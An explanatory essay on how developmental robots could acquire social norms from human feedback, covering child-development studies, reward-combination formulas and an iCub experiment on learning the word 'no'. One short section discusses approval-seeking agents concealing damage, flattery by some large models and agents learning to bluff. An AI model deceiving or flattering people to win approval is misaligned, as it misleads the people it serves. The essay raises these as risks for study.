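# How robots acquire social norms through interaction, and what carries over to large models

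## Norms, child development and robots that learn like children

Developmental robotics is the design of robots that acquire abilities step by step through their own experience, much as children do. Most of the field's work concerns movement, perception and first words. A small part bears on social norms, because a robot that learns from people will sooner or later meet someone who tells it to stop, takes an object back or frowns. What a machine can learn from such encounters matters more widely now that large models (language and multimodal systems trained on vast data and then adjusted by further training) advise people and act for them. Children encounter norms through caregivers and playmates, while large models encounter them mainly in text and later in judgments of their answers.

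### What a norm is

A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and may enforce. Suppose a mug sits unattended on a colleague's desk, and in a month of observation nobody else drinks from it. The observations alone don't show why. The mug may be too far from the coffee machine, which would make the pattern a mere regularity. Everyone may dislike its chipped rim, which would be a shared preference. The office may have a convention, a shared way of doing something that people follow because others do, such as keeping personal mugs on desks and common mugs in the kitchen. Or people may expect one another to leave the mug alone, so that if someone took it, others would object, perhaps including a colleague with no stake in the mug. Only this last case is a norm. Conventions often become norms in this way, and psychologists call a norm conventional when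 its content is arbitrary but people insist on it anyway.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a conference paper on what a robot needs to represent and learn norms, makes the same distinction by defining a norm as an instruction that enough members of a community follow and demand of each other. Putting milk in coffee is common but is not a norm, because people don't demand it of each other as they do queuing. The definition leaves out punishment because a community might maintain a norm without ever having to punish anyone. The paper also describes two properties of norms that matter for learning. First, norms depend heavily on context. When the researchers asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named were specific to the scene. Second, demands vary in strength, from frowning on something to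 forbidding it.

According to the same paper, a newcomer can learn about the mug from four kinds of evidence: explicit instruction, other people's behaviour, what those people gain or lose by it, and approval or disapproval. Prohibitions are hard to learn this way because there is usually nothing to see when everyone obeys one, and nobody is praised for leaving a mug where it is. Disapproval is far more informative, but it comes only after someone has taken the mug, so a learner that relies on it has to break the norm first or watch somebody else break it.

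### How children acquire norms

For *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, Dahl (2016) had observers film 26 families at home in the western United States when a child in the family was about 14, 19 and 24 months old. Over 72 visits of two and a half hours each, they recorded 1,861 situations in which a mother tried to stop the child or criticised what it did, about ten an hour. Most concerned mess and inconvenience (56%) or the child's own safety (38%), and only 6% concerned harm to others. Mothers gave a reason in 41% of the situations, but rarely one based on ownership, for which Dahl's coding scheme gives the example "That's mommy's cup".

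Mothers were firmest about harm to others. In those situations, 90% of their commands were direct orders rather than suggestions or questions, compared with roughly three quarters in other situations, and they seldom gave in. Children stopped at once in 59% of situations involving harm to others, compared with 42% for safety and 46% for inconvenience. Immediate compliance did not change reliably with age, but verbal protest rose from 1% of situations at 14 months to 12% at 24 months. The families were mostly college-educated, and Dahl had no comparison group of children who heard fewer prohibitions. The figures therefore show what children hear, but not what they learn from it. The psychoanalyst René Spitz thought that one thing they learn is the word "no".

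A child who obeys a parent may only want to avoid trouble, so Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, looked at what children do when somebody else breaks a rule. In one of their made-up games, "daxing", the player pushes a block across a board with a wooden bat until it falls into a gutter. The experimenter also tilted the board so that the block slid in, and marked that as a mistake. A puppet named Max then announced that he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control condition, the experimenter had presented both actions as equal options, and Max said only that he would show the child something before tilting the board. Each of 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds saw both conditions, with different games. The three-year-olds protested in explicitly normative language ("It does not go like this!") significantly more often when the act was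 a mistake. The two-year-olds showed no reliable difference on that measure, but an effect across both ages emerged when the researchers also counted simple commands such as "Take the stick!"

A further experiment, with 24 three-year-olds, had a stricter control. Every child learned the game, and Max always built with the blocks, but he first said either that he would dax or that he would rather build. The children objected mainly when he had said he would dax, so they were applying the rule according to whether he had joined the game. Two-year-olds showed a similar pattern in a simplified version, again only on the measure that includes simple commands.

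These children all came from German daycare centres. *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* (Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues, 2022) tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, among them city children in Leipzig and Pune, herders in Kenya and recently settled hunter-gatherers in Namibia. Half the children learned to sort objects by colour and half by shape. An observer then watched one peer who had learned the same rule and one who had learned the other. Observers intervened about three and a half times as often when the peer had learned the other rule. The peer with the matching rule always came first, so order may account for some of the difference. The team had expected the weakest effect among the hunter-gatherers, but their statistical model estimated the highest rate of intervention there and the lowest in Leipzig. Only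 20 of the 188 players switched to the observer's rule. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* describes children learning their community's norms from other children as well as from parents, by watching and by practising in play and work.

Researchers disagree about what the protests mean. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so experiments with games reveal little about social development. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, also ask how much protest can reveal about early normative understanding. The mug example gives the objection about games some support, since taking the mug wrongs its owner, while tilting a board wrongs nobody. But mere dislike of an action doesn't easily explain why children tolerate it from a puppet who has opted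 out of the game.

Children can also recognise a norm without following it. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, children aged three and a half chose items for a pretend tea party, then heard another person endorse different ones, either as what the group always does or as a personal preference. They were more likely to give up their own choice for the group's way than for one person's preference, though they conformed only 28% of the time.

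The evidence about infants is weaker. Since 2007, influential experiments have suggested that babies in their first year prefer a character who helps another to one who hinders. ManyBabies 4, which Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024) report in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tried to replicate this result with the original scene, in which one character pushes a struggling climber up a hill and another pushes it down. The analysis covered 567 infants from 37 laboratories, and 49% of those who saw the climber chose the helper, about what chance would give. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) have since found in an online experiment, reported in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, that 11-month-olds look more at a puppet who returns a lost ball than at one who takes it away, though looking is a different measure from choosing. In their follow-up experiments,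 the preference became unreliable once a puppet acted out of character in one scene out of five. They maintain that meta-analyses support the preference despite the failed replications. Even if infants do prefer helpers, this is still a preference in the sense used above, as is toddlers' willingness to help strangers without reward, because neither requires the child to expect anything of anyone.

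Researchers still disagree about how much of norm learning is inborn. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *Normativity*, describe one camp that credits humans with an innate psychology of norms and another that holds that children acquire norms through general associative and reinforcement learning. Other theorists take a middle position, granting children some natural capacity for cooperation or sympathy and attributing the rest to experience. If general learning is enough, a robot with a body, a teacher and a good learning rule has everything it needs in principle, but if not, its builders must add whatever is missing.

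### Robots modelled on children

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, hoping that a child's brain contains little mechanism. Nguyen (2024) quotes this passage at the start of *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*. Turing's paper also proposed teaching the program with a punishment signal, which would make the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal, which would make them more likely. Turing did not think this would be enough, because a teacher with no other way to communicate can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given.

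Roboticists took up the idea in earnest around 2001. That year Minoru Asada and colleagues proposed "cognitive developmental robotics" as a way to design humanoid robots, and Juyang Weng and colleagues argued in *Science* for "autonomous mental development". In the approach Weng and colleagues described, an engineer writes a developmental program that contains nothing specific to the tasks the robot will face, and the robot learns those tasks through its sensors, its own actions and its human teachers. Also in 2001, researchers met in Lund, Sweden, for the first workshop on epigenetic robotics, a name that stresses development through interaction with the environment. The workshops became an annual series and later merged with the International Conference on Development and Learning. The European project RobotCub, which began in 2004, gave researchers a common robot body, the iCub. It is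 a humanoid the size of a small child, about a metre tall, with 53 degrees of freedom and openly published designs, and dozens of laboratories have worked with it.

Nguyen traces the field to two ideas. One is that thinking depends on an agent's body and what it can do, which fits a machine that learns by trial and error. The other is that children learn by instruction and by watching others, including seeing them rewarded or punished, which fits imitation learning, where a machine learns from demonstrations. Trial and error is slow, and human teachers run out of patience, forget things and give ambiguous or poor examples. Nguyen's own robots combine the two methods and use an internal measure of their progress to choose when to ask for help and from whom. The skills they learn are movements and sequences of movements, as in most of the field. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026),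 a monograph on machines that act in the physical world, still lists developmental robotics among its foundations, alongside the pretraining of multimodal models.

### Reinforcement learning and the training of large models

Reinforcement learning makes Turing's punishment signal precise. At each step an agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a number r as its reward (negative for a penalty) and arrives in a new state s′. The goal is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects the largest total reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after action a in state s. After every step it corrects the estimate by a fraction α of the error: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. Suppose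 a robot takes the mug while the owner watches, the owner scolds it (r = −1) and the episode ends, so there is no future reward to add. With α = 0.5 the estimate for taking the mug falls from 0 to −0.5, and after a second scolding to −0.75. The estimate for leaving the mug alone is still 0, so the robot now prefers that action. But a simple table of values has a separate entry for taking the mug when the owner is out of the room, and that entry is also still 0. The formula has no term for an owner, a group or an expectation. Whether the scolding changes what the robot does when the owner is away depends on how the system represents states.

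Developers train a large model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. People state, break and argue about norms in text, so a pretrained model can continue a story about a stolen mug with a fitting reproach, even though nobody has trained it to leave mugs alone. Multimodal models also learn from images or sound. Preference training follows, usually after some training on example answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then shifts the large model towards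 answers with high scores, commonly with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Some developers use written principles for part of this training. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and a model then judges pairs of answers by such a list. The correction comes from a rater or another model, and seldom from a person whom the behaviour has harmed.

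### Four tests of acquisition

A change in behaviour is easy to measure, but it does not settle whether a learner has acquired a norm. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* argues that systems that learn from rewards or observed behaviour generally match human conduct without representing any norm, so they cannot tell a norm from a habit or notice that two norms conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes less demanding views, including that a reinforcement learner's stored map of rewards is an implicit representation of norms, and that some norms exist in patterns of interaction and not in any individual mind. While this dispute remains unresolved, it is safer to judge learners by their behaviour under well-chosen conditions, which also allows children, robots and large models to be compared on the same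 terms.

The weakest test is avoidance, or whether the learner later refrains from an act that someone has stopped. The scolded Q-learner passes, at least while the owner watches. A robot that now avoids all mugs, or all desks, also passes, so passing shows little more than that the feedback had an effect. Dahl's compliance figures don't measure even avoidance, since they record whether a child stopped at the time.

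A test of extension checks whether a learner applies a norm to new cases, but only where it holds. A newcomer who has heard complaints about the mug should also leave a colleague's umbrella alone, yet still use the common cups in the kitchen, and the mug itself once its owner has offered it. The exceptions matter as much as the new cases, because a learner that avoids everything has generalised widely but missed the norm. The experiments of Rakoczy and colleagues are a good template for such tests because they keep the act the same and change only whether it breaks a norm.

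Unprompted compliance means following an applicable norm when no instruction mentions it. If a user asks a language model whether one may take a colleague's mug and the model answers no, it has shown that it knows the norm. But as the children at the tea party showed, an agent that knows a norm may not follow it. To test unprompted compliance, an experimenter could tell an agent only to fetch coffee and see whether it takes a colleague's mug when that mug is the nearest one. Leaving the mug is stronger evidence of compliance if the owner is away and the agent can't be penalized.

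The enforcement test checks whether the learner holds others to the norm. *The emergence of human prosociality* explains why this matters. Someone who follows a norm may only want to avoid sanctions, whereas an unaffected bystander who corrects a violator shows concern for the group's way of doing things. Enforcement must be judged more carefully in machines, since a programmer can easily make a robot reproach violators. It is informative when a learner that has only received corrections begins to correct others without separate training. Failing this test is also harder to interpret than failing the others, because a household robot that knows the norm might still have good reason not to correct guests.

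## Proposals for robots that learn norms from social feedback

Scolding lowered the Q-learner's estimate for taking the mug only because somebody had decided that a scolding counts as −1. The builders of a real robot have to decide which human reactions count as good or bad, how to combine them, and how the robot can learn about acts that nobody wants it to try. Most of the answers so far are designs on paper. They show what designers thought a norm-learning robot would need, but give little evidence of whether they were right.

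### A need for company

In *From Social Interaction to Ethical AI* (2018), Matthias Rolf, Nigel Crook and Jochen Steil set out a developmental roadmap. Much of the debate about machine ethics had concerned dilemmas that people themselves can't agree on, such as whom a self-driving car should hit if it must hit someone. They propose the more modest aim of having a robot learn what the people around it find socially acceptable, and leave universal ethics aside. A robot could learn this from interaction because people show every day what they accept.

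A frown has no effect on a robot unless the robot's design assigns frowns a value. The next step is therefore to build in a need for social interaction, an internal quantity that rises when people engage with the robot and falls when they ignore it. A person who turns away then penalises the robot by leaving this need unmet, whereas Turing's teacher had to send a punishment signal.

Loss of attention is a crude signal, though, because a colleague who walks off may be offended or just late for a meeting. The roadmap adds language, social bonds and memory. Language could let the colleague name the act that offended them. A social bond could make one person's displeasure count more than a stranger's. Memory could let the robot connect its owner's coolness this afternoon with the mug it took this morning. This matters most for acts that nobody sees at the time.

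It is less clear that the signal would teach the right norms, because someone who objects to an act often comes closer and talks more. The mothers in Dahl's study gave their firmest orders when a child was hurting someone. A robot rewarded for any interaction might take the mug again to get another scolding. The design works only if the robot can tell friendly attention from angry attention, or if people do turn away when they object. Experiments are needed to find out how people give feedback in practice.

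### Can good deeds pay for harm?

Rolf, Crook and Steil also argue against adding up good and bad, which is the usual way of combining them. Suppose that hurting someone scores −10 and serving a coffee scores +1. A robot that shoves a person away from the coffee machine and then serves eleven cups has a total of −10 + 11 = +1. A robot that stands and waits has 0, so the robot that shoved someone gets the higher score.

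The argument holds only if the robot has to shove to serve the coffees. If it could wait a minute and still serve ten cups, waiting would score 10 and the robot would wait. The result also depends on how much later rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.9 and one cup per step, even an endless run of coffees is worth only 9 at the moment of the shove, so it never outweighs the penalty. With γ = 0.95, the coffees outweigh the penalty from the fifteenth cup.

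A designer might respond by raising the penalty to 1,000. That deters deliberate shoves but can make the robot useless where accidents are possible. If each trip through a busy kitchen has a 1 in 500 chance of hurting someone, the expected penalty per trip is 2. The coffee is worth only 1, so the robot doesn't fetch it. The designer also doesn't fully control penalties that come from people's reactions, because a mild reproach for a serious act counts as a small penalty.

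The roadmap instead proposes a set of needs that the robot can fully satisfy. A fifth helping of food adds nothing for someone who is full, and no amount of food makes up for thirst. If praise for coffee stops counting after three cups, eleven cups earn only 3 points, and the shove still leaves the robot at −7.

Rolf later turned the idea into a formula called MORE (Multi-Objective Reward Exponentials). In *Getting Priorities Right*, Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022) have the robot maximise V = −Σ exp(−V_k), where V_k is the expected total reward for need k. If there are two needs, serving coffee and not hurting people, and both are at 0, V is −(1 + 1) = −2. After the shove and eleven coffees, ignoring discounting, V is −(e^−11 + e^10), or about −22,026. A thousand more coffees would make almost no difference, because they can only shrink the first term, which was only 1 at the start.

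The formula keeps needs separate but still adds up the rewards within each need. Suppose the shove lowers a social need by 10 points and each friendly exchange afterwards restores 1. Eleven friendly exchanges then leave the need 1 point above where it started. The roadmap's own penalty, lost attention, can be offset in the same way because the robot can regain attention. Coffee can therefore no longer offset harm, but friendly exchanges still can unless the designer gives harm its own need that nothing replenishes.

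### Replies from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the same sum appears in Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward can capture everything we mean by goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify exactly what conditions goals must meet for this to be true.

One well-developed alternative is constrained reinforcement learning. The agent maximises the expected total of one reward, V(r₀), while keeping the expected totals of the others at or above thresholds, V(r_i) ≥ θ_i. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), explains why the thresholds cannot in general be folded into a single reward. Its simplest example can be adapted to a robot that meets people in a narrow corridor and should give way at least half the time. Each time it gives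 way, it loses one point for time and gains one for courtesy. The best policy under this constraint is to give way at random, exactly half the time. If the two rewards are instead added together, with courtesy weighted by λ, giving way scores λ − 1. The robot then never gives way if λ is below 1 and always does if λ is above 1. If λ is exactly 1, every policy is equally good, so the combined reward does not favour giving way half the time.

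However, constraints do not automatically prevent compensation. In another example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, an agent starts in a left or a right state. Moving from left to right gives −1 on the constrained signal, starting on the right gives +1, and the expected total must not fall below 0. If the agent starts on the left three times in four, the best permitted policy makes the seemingly forbidden move in a third of those starts, because the +1 from starts on the right offsets the penalty. For harm, the obvious fix is a signal that records only penalties.

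*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) responds to a paper by David Silver and colleagues, who held that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. It argues, among other things, that weighted sums can never select certain compromises. Suppose a robot can be fast and rude (10 for speed, 0 for courtesy), slow and courteous (0 and 10), or middling at both (4 and 4). If the weights add to 1, the middling robot always scores 4 and one of the extremes scores at least 5. No weighted sum will therefore pick the middling robot, even though an office might well prefer it.

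Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by several objectives only if the ranking is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of those objectives. A ranking that puts safety strictly first, or that demands a minimum of safety before it counts anything else, fails this condition except in degenerate cases. But they also note that a single reward can make a particular policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Serving coffee without ever shoving can be such a policy. However, learning in a complex environment seldom reaches the optimum, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that the robot will end up with.

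Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, show that no reward that stays fixed over time can express a wide class of goals, including constrained problems. A learning algorithm can change the weights instead. In the method the blog post describes, the weight on a constraint rises while the agent violates it and falls while the agent satisfies it. MORE does something similar, since an extra point counts for more when the need is less satisfied.

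The eleven-coffees example is therefore a good argument against a fixed sum with badly chosen numbers, but a weaker one against summed reward in general. Giving the robot needs that can be satisfied is one of several possible fixes. For harm, a constraint that records only penalties looks simpler and harder to get around.

### What later work tested

Al-Husaini and Rolf (2021) went on to build the part of the roadmap that deals with combining needs. *Priority-objective reinforcement learning* adds a threshold to MORE so that urgent needs come first. They report that weighted sums and strict rankings depended heavily on the exact reward values chosen at design time, while the modified formula performed adequately in every case they tried.

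Their 2022 experiments compared this version with a weighted sum in two simulated grid worlds, one of 7 by 7 squares and one of 7 by 20. The agent had to keep up its energy and physical health, either as one combined objective or as two, and it also received a curiosity reward for visiting squares it had rarely visited. With thresholds, the survival objectives took priority until they reached 5. The weighted-sum agent in effect explored at the expense of its own upkeep. Over ten runs of 100,000 steps in each condition, the total for the first survival objective was significantly negative in 44% to 97% of time steps with the weighted sum, and in 1% to 10% with the thresholds.

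Al-Husaini and Rolf do not report which weights they gave the summing agent, so a better-tuned sum might have narrowed the gap. More importantly for norms, the grid worlds contain no people to praise the agent, scold it or turn away. The experiments support the claim that separate needs protect an important objective from a tempting one, but they do not test the social half of the roadmap. A separate line of work, on homeostatic robots, studies robots with internal needs that do interact with people.

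### Learning about harm without doing it

Rolf, Crook and Steil point out that a robot must not learn by trial and error that hurting people is wrong, so it needs feedback on acts it has not performed. The robot and the teacher therefore need a way to refer to an act without carrying it out, which is the main reason the roadmap requires language.

Bertram Malle, Paul Bello and Matthias Scheutz share the premise in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*. They would not let learning agents experiment on people. They also observe that people express disapproval less often in societies where most people follow the norms, yet those are the societies where one would want to raise a robot.

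Suppose the robot says it will take the mug on the desk, and someone replies, "No, that's Anna's." In the Q-learning formula, a correction applies to a state and an action the agent has just experienced. Here the state and the action have only been described in words. The robot has to translate "taking Anna's mug" into the same internal representation it uses when it sees a mug through its camera, and then lower its estimate of that action's value. If the translation is poor, the robot will answer correctly in conversation but still take the mug.

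Besides using language, a robot can learn without doing damage by watching somebody else get scolded, practising in simulation, or reaching so slowly that a person has time to stop its arm. But watching requires that someone else do the harm. Simulation requires a designer who already knows which simulated acts to penalise, and Malle, Bello and Scheutz suspect that creating such worlds may be as hard as building in the norms from the start. Reaching slowly helps only with visible movements, not with lying. The case for language is therefore strong for rare and serious harms but weaker for everyday rules about mugs. In *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz also count norms and a moral vocabulary among the five elements of a robot's moral competence. Large models start from language, because their training text contains a great many judgments of acts that they have never been in a position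 to perform.

### What the robot has to store

Motivating a robot to heed people doesn't settle what it should remember from what they tell it. According to *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, an agent complies with a norm only if it knows that people follow the norm and demand it of one another, and acts for that reason. By this definition, a robot that leaves the mug alone because its last attempt went badly isn't complying with a norm.

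Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest writing a norm as 𝔻(A, C), a relation between an action A and a context C, with a value from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). Taking a mug from Anna's desk might have a value of 0.1, and taking one from the common shelf 0.5. A confidence interval around the value represents how widely people follow the norm. The robot needs both quantities because one can change without the other. When norms change, people sometimes keep demanding behavior that fewer and fewer of them practice. Agreement also varies widely, from 94% down to 21% among the eight norms that people named most often for everyday scenes.

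The robot would estimate how strongly a community demands something from how consistently people comply, how forcefully they urge others to, and how severely they react to violations. Observation alone will usually not reveal how many people obey a norm, so the designer would supply a starting estimate, which the robot would correct by watching people and asking them.

The robot must also recognise which context it is in. It could infer from enough clues that it is in a library and then activate the library's norms, or it could react to single features, such as someone else's phone or a person giving a speech, and rely on the right features usually occurring together. In 2019, before current multimodal models, Malle, Bello and Scheutz judged that machines could not yet recognise who is doing what, in which role and where.

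Planning is also difficult because checking every possible action against every prohibition soon becomes unmanageable. The proposal is to guide planning mainly by the prescriptions for the current context. If a goal is not among them, the robot asks about it. This is cautious, but a coffee robot that asks about every unlisted errand would annoy its owners.

Norms also conflict, and the two proposals differ on how to handle this. The algorithm that *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* cites as an example minimises the aggregate penalty for violations, with higher penalties for stronger norms and longer violations. If the aggregate is a plain sum, the problem of the eleven coffees recurs, because a robot might break one norm of weight 10 to avoid breaking eleven norms of weight 1. That may be right for small matters of etiquette, but where a person would get hurt, the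 designer would again need something that the other norms can't outweigh.

Existing learning methods meet few of these requirements. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers what people value from what they do and what rewards they receive. On its own, it can't distinguish acts that benefit the actor from acts that benefit the community, or norms for everyone from norms for only some people. A robot using this method in a classroom would conclude that the teacher was breaking rules that in fact apply only to students.

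### Approval as a goal

The main objection to these proposals is that a robot that needs approval may learn whatever gets approval. If it has broken Anna's mug, saying nothing may serve its social need better than admitting it. It may also learn to flatter, as some large models trained on human judgments have. Vamplew and colleagues describe the same risk for agents that trade a household's solar power, which might learn that bluffing in the market is profitable even though nobody wants them to bluff. Memory and lasting bonds would help if people eventually discovered the deception, since the robot would have more to lose, but they would also give it more reason to hide the deception.

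Learning from social feedback also depends on whose approval counts. If the standard is what the surrounding people accept, a robot among bullies will learn to bully. The definition of a norm in Malle, Bello and Scheutz's *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* has the same consequence, because it puts no limits on what a norm may require. They discuss teachers who corrupt a robot, and mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse within a day of its release in 2016. They reply that children face bad teachers too, and that we have to trust communities to make up for them. That is a fair answer when a decent community has a few bad teachers, but it doesn't help when the community as a whole teaches bad norms.

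They also recommend a hybrid approach in which designers install a starting set of legal, moral and social norms, and the robot then learns new ones and updates the old. Somebody must choose that starting set and decide which parts of it later learning may overwrite. This requires judging, for at least a short list of acts, what is right as opposed to merely accepted, a question that Rolf, Crook and Steil put aside.

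Vamplew and colleagues agree that people will not settle such questions permanently, but draw a different conclusion. They would keep the objectives separate so that overseers can see which trade-off a system made and change it, often without retraining. The system would also ask people to decide when it can't tell which trade-off they would want. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system can't reach anyone responsible, it tries to shut down safely. For a robot in a bad workplace, the responsible people would have to come from outside that workplace.

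## Teaching a robot the word "no"

A robot told "No, that's Anna's" has to link the word "no" to its own perceptions, actions or affective states, which roboticists call grounding. "Mug" is easier to ground because the robot can link it to what its camera sees when people say it. "No" names nothing that a camera could pick out, yet it is usually among the first ten words a child says. A group based at the University of Hertfordshire tried to teach the word to an iCub robot by having ordinary people talk to it and, in one experiment, forbid it things. *Robots Learning to Say "No"* (Förster, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) reports that, to the group's surprise, the robot used "no" less appropriately after the sessions with prohibitions than after similar sessions without them, even though the prohibitions supplied plenty of "no"s.

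### Two explanations of a child's first "no"

René Spitz proposed in 1957 that children learn to say "no" from being forbidden things. An infant reaches for something, and a parent says "no" and stops them. The infant comes to link the resulting frustration with the word. Later the child takes over the parent's role and says "no" to reject things. As usually summarised, the hypothesis doesn't specify what has to frustrate the child, which turned out to matter a great deal for the robot.

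An alternative explanation goes back to work by Joanna Ryan and Roy Pea in the 1970s. Parents often put a small child's feelings into words. When a child turns away from the spoon, a parent may say "No, you don't like that". Psychologists call such a remark an intent interpretation. The child is already reluctant when it hears "no", so it only needs to link the word with the feeling and doesn't have to take over anybody's role. The two explanations are compatible, since a child could learn from both kinds of remark.

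Both require a learner with something like feelings. The Hertfordshire robot's affective state was only a single number between −1 and 1, which controlled its face and movements.

### How the robot stored and retrieved words

The robot, called Deechee, sat across a table from a participant, with five cardboard boxes between them. Each box showed a shape, such as a heart or a square, and the experimenters gave each box a positive, negative or neutral value for the session. If the participant held up a box with a positive value, Deechee smiled and held out its hand. If the value was negative, it frowned and turned its head away, sometimes several times, which some participants took for a head shake. It watched neutral boxes without reaching for them.

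All word learning happened between sessions. The researchers transcribed the participant's speech by hand, and software divided it into utterances and took the most emphasised word from each. This was the word with the highest product of pitch, energy and duration, after the three were put on a common scale. In "No, you can't touch that", it might well be "no". The software then stored the word with a record of Deechee's situation during the utterance: what it was doing, which box was in view, whether it detected a face, its affective value and whether anything was pushing against its arm. If the situation changed during the utterance, the software stored the word twice, once with each record.

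In the next session, the program used a nearest-neighbour method. About 30 times a second, it found the three stored records most similar to Deechee's current situation and retrieved the word that went with them. Each time it retrieved a word, it raised that word's score and lowered the scores of the others. When a score passed a threshold, Deechee said the word. The program then blocked that word until Deechee had said another one or the situation had changed.

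Deechee could not hear anything during a session, so it could answer a question only by luck. It started with an empty vocabulary for each participant, and everything it said to a person came from what that person had said earlier. The method is a very simple form of associative learning, because the program stores what occurs together and has no goals or rewards.

### With and without forbidden boxes

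The researchers tested the two explanations in separate experiments. *Robots That Say "No"* (Förster, Saunders and Nehaniv, 2017) describes the rejection experiment, in which ten adults each had five sessions of about five minutes with Deechee. The researchers asked participants to teach Deechee about the boxes and to talk to it as if it were a two-year-old. They told participants that Deechee had likes and dislikes, but not that the study was about negation. The values of the boxes changed from session to session, so participants couldn't know which ones Deechee would refuse and offered it some that it "disliked".

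Ten other adults took part in the prohibition experiment. In their first three sessions, coloured dots on the side facing the participant marked two or three boxes that Deechee was not allowed to touch. The researchers showed participants how to push the robot's arm back if it tried. A push immediately made Deechee's affective value negative, and the robot frowned. The last two sessions had no forbidden boxes and were the same as in the rejection experiment, so that the researchers could compare how well the robot used negation under equal conditions.

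The researchers expected participants to forbid things, and to use at least as many negation words, with at least as much emphasis, as people do when describing reluctance. Because participants in the prohibition group would say "no" for two reasons instead of one, the researchers also expected that group's robot to use negation more appropriately. To measure this, a coder watched the sessions and judged whether each of the robot's negative utterances made sense in the conversation. A second coder checked a fifth of them.

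### Plenty of "no"s, often out of place

People used negative utterances more often when the robot displayed moods. In an earlier experiment with the same robot and nearly the same set-up but no affective displays, "no" was only the 50th most frequent word. Compared with that experiment, negative utterances were more than four times as frequent in the rejection experiment and almost five times as frequent in the prohibition experiment.

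Prohibitions made up 21% of all negative utterances in the prohibition experiment (200 of 946), more than any other kind, even though participants had reason to forbid anything in only three of the five sessions. Interpretations such as "you don't like it" and questions such as "you don't like it?" made up 18% each. Prohibitions were also the most emphatic, with a negation word as the most emphasised word in 61% of them, compared with 38% of the interpretations and 42% of the questions. By these figures, prohibitions gave the robot about 121 negation words to store, compared with about 71 from the questions and 66 from the interpretations.

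Förster and colleagues also report that every prohibition contained a negation word, and count this in favour of prohibitions as a source. But this result was guaranteed because the coders sorted only utterances that contained a negation word, which excluded prohibitions such as "Stop!" and "Leave it". The finding about emphasis is less affected, because a prohibition can contain "can't" and still stress "touch".

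The robot's own negation, by contrast, was apt less often after prohibitions than in the rejection experiment. The study's preprint, *Robots Learning to Say 'No'* by Förster, Saunders and colleagues (2018), gives the full counts for the last two sessions. The coder judged 41 of 136 negative utterances (30%) apt after prohibitions and 57 of 84 (68%) in the rejection experiment. Averaging over participants instead of utterances gives 33% and 74%, or 28% and 64% without participants whose robots produced fewer than ten negative utterances. The difference is statistically significant either way.

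In the preprint's counts for all five sessions, the robot's negation was apt in 50% of cases with prohibitions and 66% without. Subtracting the last two sessions leaves 100 apt utterances out of 146 with prohibitions (68%) and 91 out of 140 without (65%). So while there were forbidden boxes on the table, the robot did just as well as in the rejection experiment, a result the published paper doesn't discuss.

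Part of the reason may be that a "no" is easy to accept as apt when there is something for it to refer to. Toddlers sometimes say "no" to themselves as they reach for something forbidden, and the coder found 42 robot utterances that resembled this. In the earlier sessions 25 of 29 seemed apt, compared with 5 of 13 in the last two, when nothing was forbidden. But the earlier sessions show no gap even when these utterances are left out. The robot had picked up many of its "no"s around forbidden boxes, and it may have kept saying them after the prohibition ended. The last two sessions are still the fair comparison, because the conditions were equal only then. But the 30% was measured just after the robot's circumstances had changed, so it would be wrong to read it as the robot's general level.

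### Why the timing went wrong

An associative learner of this kind needs to hear the word while it is in the negative state. The researchers had assumed that participants would say "no" while pushing the arm away. To check this, they lined up the transcripts with the robot's log of its arm sensor and its affective value. Only 18% of prohibitions fell entirely within a push. In 46% of cases there was no push, and in 12% the words came before the push. In the rest, the words came after a push, came between two pushes or partly overlapped with one.

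Participants also kept Deechee from touching a box by holding it out of reach. This would probably have bothered a toddler, but Deechee's affective value could turn negative only in response to a disliked box or a push against its arm, so the robot kept smiling at the box while the participant said "no".

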